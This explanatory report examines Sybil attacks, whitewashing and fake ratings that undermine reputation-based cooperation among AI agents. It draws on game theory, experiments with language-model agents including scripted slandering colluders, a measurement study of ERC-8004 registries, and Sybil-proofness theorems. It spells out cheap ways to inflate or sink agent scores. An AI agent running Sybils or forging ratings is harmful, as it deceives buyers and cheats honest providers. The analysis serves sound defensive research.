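# Sybil attacks and gamed reputation systems as threats to cooperation among AI agents

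## How reputation lets AI agents cooperate, and how extra identities undermine it

A reputation mechanism is a rule that turns reports or records of past dealings into a score, so that strangers can judge whom to trust. AI agents, which are programs that plan and act for a person or organisation (the agent's principal), need something like this when they hire or pay one another. A score is attached to an identity, which is the name, key or account by which others know an agent, and one principal may hold many identities. Identities that a principal secretly runs and presents as independent are called Sybils. A Sybil attack uses them to gain influence, trust or resources that a single identity would not get.

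Suppose a small publisher's agent needs a translation service. It searches an open registry, of the kind that has existed for AI agents since January 2026, and finds three providers it has never dealt with. Two have a handful of fairly good ratings. The third has forty perfect ones, so the agent pays it and receives unusable text. Choosing the provider with the best ratings was sensible, but the third provider's owner had posted all forty using identities that the owner controlled. The publisher loses a fee, and the two honest providers lose a customer and some of their reason to do careful work.

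An agent's exposure to cheating depends on who governs the system it operates in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central governing authority. An organisation that runs the whole system can remove a cheat, but nobody has that power in an open environment, so an agent's protection there depends heavily on what it can learn about other agents.

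### Cooperation between agents that may never meet again

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can deter cheating directly, because each can stop cooperating with a partner that cheats. This threat does not work if an agent's next partner is always new. Agents can instead use indirect reciprocity, in which each agent helps only those that have helped others.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, use the donation game to analyse how reputation supports cooperation. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient, and the donor decides whether to bear a cost that brings the recipient a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, and a donor in one round is a recipient in the next. Suppose everyone helps only those who have never wrongly refused to help. An agent that helps bears the cost now and receives the benefit a round later, while an agent that refuses avoids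 the cost but receives nothing from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one, is at least the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is one third.

The result is fragile. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal refusal is the only equilibrium if only the two parties see what the donor did, or if everyone knows which round is the last. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own behavior. Public reports make cooperation possible again, but universal refusal remains an equilibrium, and untruthful reports can lead to it.

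In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that, in general, players must see enough of their partners' past dealings and be likely to play again for reputation to sustain cooperation. In practice, this requires persistent identities, because a partner's past is visible only if it is recorded under a name the partner still uses. It also requires honest reports from the people or agents who describe that past, since false ones tell players nothing reliable about a partner.

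Agents cannot avoid the second requirement by trusting only what they have seen themselves. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) cite a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when individuals form their opinions independently. Agents must therefore share some opinions so that their views agree, but this sharing spreads false warnings as well as useful ones. In Wu and Silva's simulations, how far opinions travelled affected how much the agents cooperated, though these agents learn by trial and error and are not language models.

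*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a broad survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, touches on both requirements. The section on commitment and trust warns that agents may "garner little trust" by default, partly because a deployer can easily create or destroy them. It suggests unique agent identifiers as a basis for reputation systems, and adds that an agent could also use a reputation to make its threats believable. The section on security describes swarms of bots or people that coordinate to manipulate rating and content-moderation systems, and says that more adaptive AI agents could do this more effectively. Neither section analyses Sybil attacks by name or works out what happens to a reputation system when one owner controls the whole swarm.

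### What happened when language-model agents had reputations

Zhu and colleagues also ran the donation game with eight language models, most of them from 2025, and gave each agent a self-interested goal. In one condition, agents could rely only on their own experience. In the other, each recipient broadcast a comment on the donor in one of five graded tones, and every agent could read the accumulated comments before acting. The table gives the share of rounds in which donors helped in games with no known end, averaged over five runs.

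| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three models varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, but gossip raised cooperation in every row. Theory predicts that agents will refuse to cooperate when they know how many rounds there will be, and in that case the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip. This suggests they were responding to incentives rather than acting from a general inclination to be kind.

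In one robustness test, which resembles a Sybil attack, Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they checked the public comments against their own experience and discounted the fabricated ones. This result is encouraging, but the test used only two colluders, and a principal who can register identities freely could add more.

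Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents more say over whom they met. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, yet each gains by cheating. The agents wrote evaluations of their partners, passed on gossip, and chose which connections to keep. Over the last five rounds they cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 9% without evaluations or gossip. The rate was 90% with evaluations alone and 46% with gossip alone, so most of the benefit came from agents keeping track of partners they had met themselves. Outsiders find this first-hand evidence the hardest kind to forge, but an agent in a large open market has little of it.

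Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to support cooperation: reputation, repeated play, contracts that attach payments to actions, and a mediator that acts for everyone who delegates to it. Contracts and mediation worked best across six models and four games, but someone has to enforce the contract, and the players have to trust the mediator. Reputation remains attractive in open environments largely because it seems to need neither an enforcer nor a trusted mediator.

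### Reports that lean towards praise

Agents' reports about each other can mislead even when no identity is fake. In another of Ren and colleagues' scenarios, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and about 90% of the gossip they wrote was positive. Agents may have earned much of this praise, since they joined the programme 85% of the time. The agents discussed most also had the highest reputations, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip.

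Zhu and colleagues' data are better evidence on this point because they include what agents wrote after seeing a refusal. Reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments, so a reader of their comments in the record would have learned less about bad conduct than the witness knew.

Agents may do little to correct an opinion once it has been posted, which favours whoever posts first. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared threads evaluating an absent third party on Moltbook, a discussion site whose account holders are AI agents, and PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for people. When an early reply agreed, the evaluation went unchallenged in 83.6% of the agent threads and 44.7% of the human ones. The two sites differ in language and subject matter (the human gossip about peers was nearly all about romantic relationships), so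 the gap may not be due only to whether the speakers were agents or people.

Bad reports are also harder to find. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. They tested whether searching with a task description would return the resource that an agent had actually used for the task. That resource appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative and 72% of the time otherwise, because failure reports are worded less like task descriptions. An attacker who adds praise to such a record is adding to the large amount already there.

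### False praise and false complaints

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that attackers create many identities to amplify their influence and to evade punishment. An attacker amplifies its influence by having its Sybils give false high ratings to its own service or false low ratings to its rivals. It evades punishment by whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

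Under Cairn's scoring formula, a resource that nobody has rated scores 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score moves towards the average rating as evidence accumulates. Old ratings lose weight, with a half-life of three days, but that matters little if the ratings arrive together. The designers intended a single report to have little effect, and one perfect rating lifts an unrated service only from 0.50 to 0.54. Twenty perfect ratings from twenty Sybils lift it to 0.90. Twenty complaints bring an honest rival that has earned twenty perfect ratings back to 0.50. A cheat whose first ten customers all complain falls to 0.18, but it can return to 0.50 by taking a new name.

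Cairn also reports how much evidence supports each score, and it leaves resources with too little evidence out of its recommendations. By the same formula, two full-weight ratings are enough to pass that filter.

Chard and colleagues simulated both kinds of false report. When some agents gave every peer the lowest possible rating, the system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents as long as the slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the slanderers approached half the population. Colluders that praised their own group and condemned everyone else also escaped detection once they were no longer outnumbered. Both failures were sudden, so there may be little warning before a system stops working. The outcome depends on who controls the majority of identities, and one principal can supply that majority where identities are easy to create.

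### Whitewashing and what it costs honest newcomers

Reputation depends on the threat that cheating today will lead to losses later, and whitewashing removes that threat. Suppose an agent gains g by cheating once, and the resulting bad record lowers its payoff by v in every later period. With a discount factor of d, the future losses add up to dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d). The agent does at least as well by staying honest as long as g is no greater than that sum. With v = 1 and d = 0.9, the loss is 9, enough to deter an agent that could gain 5.

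Suppose the agent can acquire a fresh identity at cost c, and newcomers bear a penalty P, the total value of the worse treatment they receive until they have a record. A cheat can start again under a new identity, so it never loses more than c + P, however bad its old record. If registration is nearly free and others treat newcomers as well as anyone else, c + P is close to zero, too little to deter the agent. Treating known cheats more harshly does not help, because it raises v but leaves c + P unchanged. To deter cheating that gains 5, c + P must be at least 5.

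An honest newcomer has to give up that amount too, because nobody can tell it from a cheat with a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a better arrangement could spare the newcomer. In their model, a large population pairs off at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Some players leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

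If players cannot change their names, they can cooperate almost completely by punishing only those who have just misbehaved. This strategy fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating altogether after any act of cheating, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

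Cooperation can be sustained if newcomers accept some bad treatment when they arrive. A newcomer cooperates with any established player it meets, and the established player cheats it some of the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Players stay for ten periods on average, so each loses about half a unit over a lifetime. Friedman and Resnick mention a similar practice among eBay sellers, who shipped at once to established buyers but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear.

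The model assumes the public history is accurate, so it leaves out false reports. With Sybils, honest newcomers are probably worse off than the proof suggests. A newcomer usually works off its penalty, P, by collecting good reports. An attacker's other identities can write those reports on the first day, which reduces P for the attacker but not for honest newcomers.

An entry fee replaces the bad treatment, but it keeps some participants out. In the example above, an honest provider that expects to earn 0.4 in each period, starting at once, values its future earnings at 4, so it will not pay 5 to enter. Friedman and Resnick add that money matters less to the rich, so the best available fee will often exclude poorer players and still be too small to stop the wealthiest from cheating.

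Their preferred remedy is an identifier that an intermediary issues only once to each person in a given community, using cryptography so that the intermediary does not learn which name the person has taken. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation and lets newcomers join on equal terms. For AI agents, the scheme would have to issue one identifier per principal rather than per agent, because otherwise a principal could launch a hundred agents and collect a hundred identifiers.

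## How ratings are faked in open registries of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents and publishing feedback about them on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can alter them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* (2025) so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without prior trust. The first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone who pays a small transaction fee can register an agent or rate one, and the registries do not limit a principal to one identifier. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026.

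### From registration to an average score

Suppose the owner of the dishonest translation provider from the earlier example wants to get its forty perfect ratings in an ERC-8004 registry. The owner first registers the agent using a wallet, which is a blockchain account that anyone can create. The registry issues a numbered token that represents the agent, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The owner can attach a link to a file describing the agent's services, or leave the link blank.

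The owner then needs someone to rate the agent. The registry's contract, the program that accepts and stores feedback, rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from any operator the owner has authorised to manage it. This is the only check on who may rate an agent, and it applies to wallets rather than people. The owner can therefore create a second wallet, send it enough money for the fee, and rate the agent from it. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, tells developers whose feedback is rejected for this reason to "connect a different wallet".

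A rating is a number with up to two labels, called tags, that indicate what the number measures. The reviewer may also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment, but the contract does not require or check this evidence.

When the publisher's agent looks up the provider, it gives the contract a list of reviewers and receives the plain average of their ratings. The list cannot be empty because, as *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* explains, an average over all reviewers would be open to Sybil spam. But the contract also supplies a list of everyone who has rated the provider, so a careless agent can submit that whole list and get the unfiltered average.

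Earlier drafts of the standard required the rated agent to authorise a customer before the customer could leave feedback, and a later one of those drafts, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contract has neither rule. Prior authorisation would have stopped strangers from slandering an agent. But an owner could still have authorised its own Sybils, as the *ERC 8004* draft acknowledged, and a cheat could have refused to authorise the customers it meant to cheat.

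### What it costs to move a score

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, work out how much false feedback an attacker needs to move an agent's average rating to a target t. If the agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of v makes the average (nm + v)/(n + 1), which equals t when v = (n + 1)t − nm. For example, if an agent has 10 ratings that average 70, a single rating of 290 raises the average to 90.

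The contract allows this because it accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. A long honest record gives little protection. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

A reader can block this attack by ignoring numbers outside the normal range, and Quicknode's site averages only values from 0 to 100. The attacker then has to submit several top ratings. The number needed is k = n(t − m)/(100 − t), rounded up. For the same agent, k is 20, which costs about 5 cents at Base's median fee of $0.0027 per rating. (Base is one of the blockchains that host the registries.)

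One wallet can submit all 20 ratings, because the contract does not limit how often a reviewer may rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. An attacker needs many identities only if readers count each reviewer once.

When an agent's honest ratings are high, fake low ratings can change its average more than the same number of fake high ones, because a score near the maximum has less room to rise than to fall. If ten ratings average 90, three ratings of zero lower the average to 69.

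Most agents' scores are easier to manipulate than these examples suggest, because the average rated agent has only two to seven ratings, depending on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many ratings of 100 would raise an agent's score to 90, using only tags whose ratings appeared to be on a scale from 0 to 100. The median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

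It is less certain whether the attack is profitable. Xiong and colleagues compare its cost with what agents on Base earned through x402, a protocol software agents use to pay for web services, mostly in very small amounts. The median agent with at least one traceable payment had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. Traceable payments understate some agents' income, because many payments pass through shared wallets or escrow accounts and cannot be matched to an agent. But the $0.70 is the agent's total traceable income over the study period, and nobody knows how much of it a false rating could have brought in. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether buyers consulted the scores before paying, or whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

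### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch until 13 May 2026. This gave them 173,473 agent identities and 155,300 feedback records. They also retrieved the files these records linked to, and looked for payments by reviewers on Base. They flagged reviewers as suspected Sybils if their wallets had first received money from the same source.

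| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent to a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
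| Rated agents with no feedback once flagged records go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered identities were not working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Nearly half of Ethereum's identities came from 446 transactions, each of which registered several at once. One stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

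Almost no feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues counted a record as having evidence if its linked file cited a payment or a specific task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, the team also checked the reviewers on Base and found that only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses.

A rating can be honest even when no payment is on record. The customer may have paid by another method or used a free service, and some reviewers are not customers. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* encourages infrastructure companies to test agents regularly and publish whether the agents respond, how fast, and how often they fail. Such reports can be honest and useful without any purchase, but in the registry they look the same as invented ones.

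The numbers are also hard to compare because reviewers have used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures, and those are probably not attempts at the single-rating attack described above. Tags do not fully solve the problem, because some reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others used it for scores out of 100.

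If scores reflected an agent's quality, an agent registered on two blockchains should get similar scores on both. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the two sets of scores were essentially unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.05). Reviewers on the two chains tend to rate different things, which may account for some of this. Still, the result suggests that buyers can learn little from the scores, and this test does not depend on identifying fake reviewers.

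### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

A new wallet usually needs money for its first fee, and the blockchain records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same source, and joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

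Some of the reported groups of reviewers are very hard to explain as independent customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Afterward, 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. On Ethereum, a group of nine reviewers wrote 90 records about only three agents, nearly all with a score of 100.

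These cases show large-scale coordinated rating, but they do not show that every flagged reviewer took part. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and exchanges commonly send withdrawals from a few large wallets. Two strangers who used the same exchange could therefore have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that can hold and send money) as funders, but their main text and appendices describe no exclusion for exchange wallets. Tracing funds back through several steps makes the problem worse because more trails will eventually reach an exchange.

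Platforms that set up wallets for their users raise a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues found that one account, associated with a platform called Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. They conclude that a platform can register identities without operating the agents behind them. By the same reasoning, a platform could send each user a little money for fees without controlling what the users write. If it sent the money from an ordinary wallet, the method would flag all of those users.

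The payment records add to this doubt. On Base, 770 feedback records cited a payment, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that cited payments mean little, because a reviewer can write anything in that field. But they also report that 669 of the 770 records cited a payment reference that matched a real transfer, all but one to the escrow account of a marketplace for agents. So at least 612 of the records from flagged reviewers cited a real payment. These reviewers may have copied someone else's payment reference or paid an agent that their own principal controlled. They may also have been real customers whose wallets the same platform had funded.

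The method can also miss attackers. The flagging rule excludes smart contracts, and the 80 wallets on Base received their money through one, so Xiong and colleagues found the wallets' operator only by examining the funding transaction separately. Excluding exchanges would create another gap, because an attacker could then fund each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange.

The flagged shares are best read as the proportion of reviewers who might belong to a coordinated group. Zhang, Luo and Kate similarly call the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". The true shares could be considerably lower, in which case the shares of agents left without feedback would also be lower. This uncertainty matters less for BNB Smart Chain, because a single group with highly repetitive behaviour wrote most of the feedback there.

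### Praise on Ethereum, lower scores elsewhere

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of flagged feedback by taking each agent's score with that feedback and subtracting its score without it. A positive difference means the flagged feedback raised the score. They could do this only for agents that also had some unflagged feedback: 164 on Ethereum, 154 on BNB Smart Chain and 2,677 on Base.

Flagged feedback raised agents' scores by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, the median change was only −0.2 points, but the mean was −5.2.

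Ethereum's results fit the usual pattern of owners buying praise for their agents. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that listed a service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Attackers have the most to gain from promoting agents that list a service, because these are the ones buyers can hire. Among these agents, the median boost was 15.9 points for those whose scores could be recalculated.

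The negative figures are weaker evidence of slander. The large group on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73% of its records, which would lower the average of any agent that other reviewers had rated at 90, even if nobody meant to harm it. Differences in scale could also lower averages. On Base, reviewers used one tag 957 times to record a "yes" as the number 1, and including those records in an average of scores out of 100 would lower it.

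Much of the activity on Base is hard to explain as an attempt to win customers. About 41% of the rated agents there had no link to a registration file, so a buyer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. Flagged reviewers wrote 95% of the feedback about these agents. Xiong and colleagues suggest that automated programs were rating long lists of agents one by one, but do not establish why anyone would pay for this, even at a fraction of a cent per rating.

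### Many agents can have one honest owner

AI agents can far outnumber the people who own them. Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents mentioned earlier, reportedly had more than 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026 but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The figures come from the security company Wiz, which had found the site's database exposed.

A ratio like this is not evidence of an attack, because one person might run separate agents for email, travel and research, and a company might run one for each customer. Separate identities can also make ratings more informative, because a good translation agent and a bad booking agent with the same owner get separate scores. In the ERC-8004 registries, a project called Olas holds 605 identities in one shared contract, each linked to a different service.

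The harm comes from treating these identities as independent when they are not. If one person's 88 agents all post positive reviews of a restaurant-booking service, readers who know about the common owner can count the reviews as one, but others will be misled into seeing 88 satisfied customers. The average of 88 agents per owner is also a poor guide to how many a typical owner has, since a few people with very large numbers of agents could account for most of the total.

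### Who is supposed to filter the ratings

The standard's designers expected others to build reputation systems on top of its feedback, rather than use the raw average to decide whom to trust. Ethereum's draft describes the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and gives the example of a system in which reviewers have reputations of their own. SATI's guide likewise leaves each marketplace or website to decide which feedback to count and how to weight it. One advantage is that a buyer of medical advice can apply stricter rules than a buyer of restaurant tips. Another is that no central body decides who is credible.

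Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-reputation systems this plan relies on do not yet exist. Some services do process the feedback, but they protect only their own users. These include Quicknode's site and Helixa, which calculates its own scores for agents on Base. A buyer can also trust a few reviewers it knows from elsewhere, such as an established monitoring company. That works for checking things like whether an agent responds, but a monitoring company is unlikely to know whether a translation was good.

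To make judgements of that kind, a buyer needs to assess reviewers it has never met, and the registry offers little information about them. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which maps who has rated whom under ERC-8004, found that agents rarely rated each other and that most feedback came from ordinary wallets. These reviewers usually have no ratings of their own. If reviewers began to collect ratings, an attacker could fake those too.

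Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a test for whether an agent is active and fix the units and range for each tag. They would have the contract replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. They would also tie feedback to a verifiable interaction and make influence more expensive when more money is at stake. They want a default filter that groups reviewers by funding source or verified identity and caps each group's influence. The filter would also extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group.

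They have not tested these changes, and some would achieve little alone. Suppose the ten ratings in the earlier example were all 70. If the contract used a median and counted each reviewer once, an attacker would need eleven wallets to raise the agent's score to 100. The ratings would cost about 3 cents on Base, plus the small cost of funding the wallets. The median protects an agent only if its honest reviewers outnumber the attacker's identities, so it still depends on limiting how many identities an attacker can create.

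Grouping reviewers by funding source is meant to create that scarcity, but everyday ratings would then be subject to the same uncertainties as the flagging method. Honest reviewers who funded their wallets through the same exchange might have to share one group's influence, and an attacker who knew the rule could fund wallets from several unrelated sources.

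## What can be proved about reputation that resists fake identities

Entry fees, median ratings and funding-source filters are meant to limit either how many identities a principal can create or how much those identities can achieve together. Computer scientists have studied both limits since the early 2000s, mostly for file-sharing networks, where strangers' computers store and send files for one another. Their theorems apply equally to AI agents because the results do not depend on who or what controls an identity.

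### Telling identities apart without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether a participant in an open network can establish that two strangers are different participants. His model favours the defenders because every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography stops anyone from taking over another participant's identity. It lacks only a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

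Without an authority, a participant has to test strangers itself or rely on identities it has already accepted. The only direct test is to set a task that one party could not do alone. For example, the participant could send each identity a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. This limits an attacker with one ordinary computer to one identity, but an attacker with a hundred times the computing power can still answer for a hundred. The tests also have to run simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker could solve the puzzles one after another on the same computer and pass as any number of identities.

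Vouching makes it easier to get fake identities accepted. If a participant accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker that gets q identities through the direct test can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can exploit vouching if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, it can divide them into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn. Ten honest participants will then vouch for each of its 100 identities.

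Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible unless three conditions hold: participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and more participants must vouch for an identity than there are attackers in the system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network, and markets for AI agents are further from meeting them than most. Their owners' resources may range from a laptop to a data centre, and an open registry admits new identities at any time. A non-refundable fee prevents an attacker from reusing the same resources for several identities, since nobody can spend the same money twice, but a richer principal can still buy more identities.

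Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to the storage network, would have weakened its protection against fake identities.

Douceur's result concerns telling identities apart. A reputation mechanism could still work if having extra identities brought no advantage.

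### Copying the network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, treat participants as points in a network and reports of trust as links between them. One natural design is a global score, which is the same for every observer and depends only on the pattern of links. If two participants swapped names, the scores under those names would swap too. The plain average of all an agent's ratings in an ERC-8004 registry is a score of this kind, and so is PageRank, the formula behind Google's original ranking of web pages.

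Cheng and Friedman prove that a score of this kind can be Sybil-proof only if it always gives everyone the same value, which makes it useless. In this theorem, a score is Sybil-proof if an attacker cannot use Sybils to match or overtake a participant that previously ranked above it.

The proof works by copying the honest providers. Suppose a network contains four honest providers, A, B, C and D, and A has the highest score because the other three recommend it. A fifth provider, M, ranks below A. M's owner registers four Sybils, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and gives them the same links to one another, and to and from M, as the originals have. The network now has two identical halves that meet at M, with A′ in the same position as A. Any score that depends only on the pattern of links must therefore be the same for both, even though A earned its position by satisfying customers and A′ has only fake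 recommendations.

A strict limit on identities would not solve this, because no score of this kind is Sybil-proof even when the attacker can add only one extra identity. This stronger version of the theorem appears in Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), which follow a textbook chapter, *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011).

### Starting from someone you trust

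The copying attack fails against a personalised score, which each observer calculates outward from its own dealings. The attacker can copy every participant, including the observer, but the real observer still starts the calculation from itself and can reach the copied network only through the attacker's real dealings with honest participants. Each of these dealings is an attack edge.

Maximum flow is one way to calculate such a score. Each customer has a link to each provider it has used, with a capacity equal to the amount of good work the provider has done for it. A provider's score is the most that can flow to it from the observer without exceeding any link's capacity. Suppose the publisher's agent has never dealt with C but has received 10 units of work from A and 4 from B, and C has done 6 units for A and 8 for B. At most 6 units can reach C through A and 4 through B, so C's score is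 10.

A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the observer from the provider. The link from A to C and the link from the publisher to B form a cut with a total capacity of 6 + 4 = 10. This matches C's score because the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

That equality limits Sybils. The attack edges form a cut between the observer and the Sybils, so no Sybil can score more than the total capacity of those edges, however much work the Sybils claim to have done for one another. No Sybil can score more than the attacker would have scored using one identity, either. Researchers call this property value-Sybil-proofness.

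Maximum flow does not protect rankings. Suppose the publisher has received 5 units of work from M and 4 from B, and B has also done 3 units for M. B scores 7 and M scores 5. M then reports B's work under a new identity that no one else links to. This cuts off the flow to B through M, so B's score falls to 4 and M, still at 5, ranks above it. Loiseau's slides list maximum flow as value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof, and list PathRank, which scores participants by the shortest path from the observer, as both.

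Personalised scores start from an agent's own links to others. An agent with no past dealings has no such links, so it has to start from someone else's, such as a list of providers its owner already uses.

### When every identity can collect

A guarantee about each identity's score may be enough when ranking web pages, because a website's owner mostly wants one page to rank highly, but it is not enough where every identity with a decent score can obtain something. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies systems in which participants do unpaid work for one another, such as sending files. Each participant scores the others by roughly how much work they have done minus how much they have received, and serves those with good scores. Receiving work lowers a participant's score, but when a Sybil receives work, only the Sybil's score falls, and the attacker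 can replace that Sybil with a new one.

Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker's identities receive work for nothing, or if the ratio of work received to work done grows without limit as the attacker repeats the attack. If the ratio stays below some fixed number, the attack is only weakly beneficial. They set out to prove that a strongly beneficial attack exists against every mechanism with three properties:

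- Independence of disconnected nodes: adding or removing an identity that has had no dealings changes nobody else's score.
- Symmetry: an observer's scores for others do not depend on their names. The observer itself stays fixed, so a personalised score can be symmetric in this sense, although it is not symmetric in Cheng and Friedman's.
- Single-report responsiveness: one report from a participant the observer knows, stating that a stranger did work for it, can raise the stranger's score above the default.

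All three conditions look desirable. For instance, a mechanism without single-report responsiveness might ignore everything except the observer's own experience, which would not help it judge strangers. The theorem's fourth condition is that participants cannot raise their own scores or lower their competitors' scores by lying about work.

The proof starts with an attacker that has already worked for the observer, so the observer gives its reports some weight. The attacker creates a Sybil, which at first changes no scores because it is not connected to any other agent. The attacker then reports that the Sybil has done work for it. This report would have raised a real stranger's score, and the observer cannot tell the Sybil from a stranger, so the Sybil's score rises too. If the score is high enough, the observer does work for the Sybil. The attacker has then received work without doing any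 during the attack, so Seuken and Parkes put the attack's cost at zero.

### The cost that the proof left out

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the attack does require some work. The observer gave weight to the attacker's reports only because the attacker had once done real work for it. Counting that work, the attack edge, makes the attack weakly beneficial at best. Stannat and colleagues add that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them.

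Seuken and Parkes's conditions guarantee only that one false report succeeds. They had expected an attacker to repeat the report with new Sybils, getting ever more free work in return for a fixed amount of its own. But a mechanism could satisfy the conditions and still divide the attacker's influence among all the identities the attacker vouches for, leaving less for each new one.

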